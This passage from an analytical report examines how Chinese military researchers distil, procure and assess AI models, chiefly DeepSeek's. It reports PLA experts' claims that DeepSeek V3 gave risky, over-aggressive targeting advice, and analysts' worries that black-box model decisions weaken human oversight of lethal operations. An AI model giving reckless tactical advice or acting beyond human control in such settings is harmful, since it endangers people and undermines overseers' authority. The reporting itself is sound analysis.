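Chinese military researchers have tried to get some of the American models' abilities by other means. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers with military ties had distilled models from OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs (ChinaTechNews.com, *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*, 2026). They wanted small, specialised models that could run locally. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judged in June 2025 that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely adapted foreign models for intelligence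 work.

Many of the PLA's chip requests require domestic technology, and Jamestown describes a private company, Shanxi 100 Trust, that won large military contracts with hardware based on Huawei's chips. Yet McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, some of it under export controls. Many Chinese units asked for the stronger foreign product when they saw a chance of getting it, despite the official push for self-sufficiency. They might still refuse American models that they could use only through the cloud, because a model that runs on its maker's servers is harder to isolate from the maker than a chip is.

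Cost is a more convincing reason to choose domestic models in China than in France, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. PLA researchers value them partly because they can run on less advanced Chinese processors. Some of the claimed savings matter less to a military buyer. According to one paper from the National University of Defense Technology, DeepSeek used roughly 40 percent less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, but this doesn't save money for a unit that downloads the finished model.

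Some units also want to retrain the models. The October 2024 notice for Zhipu's GLM called for local adaptation. Secrecy, cost and the ability to retrain are all reasons to choose an open-weight model, and the notices do not show which mattered most.

### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Chinese military researchers have criticised DeepSeek's reliability in print. According to Jamestown, experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They described V3 as more compact and better suited to such vehicles, but said it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the complaint about size may be about the extra computing that R1's long reasoning requires.

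If the experts were right, V3 was no more cautious an adviser than R1, despite having less RL training, which fits the result for GPT-4-Base in the 2024 crisis simulation. However, the evidence is thin, because Jamestown gives no error rates and Chinese defence institutes complained that tests of DeepSeek used small samples and were hard to reproduce on a poor network.

Other PLA analysts worried about leaks, tampering with open-source code, and "black-box" decisions that weaken human oversight of lethal operations. Supporters of wide deployment responded with a security scheme that includes watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. These measures could help keep intruders out but would not stop a properly installed model from selecting the wrong target. Institutions that backed DeepSeek also wanted military-grade testing and continued human authority over its use. None of the remedies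 Jamestown describes involves switching to an older, weaker or less agentic model.
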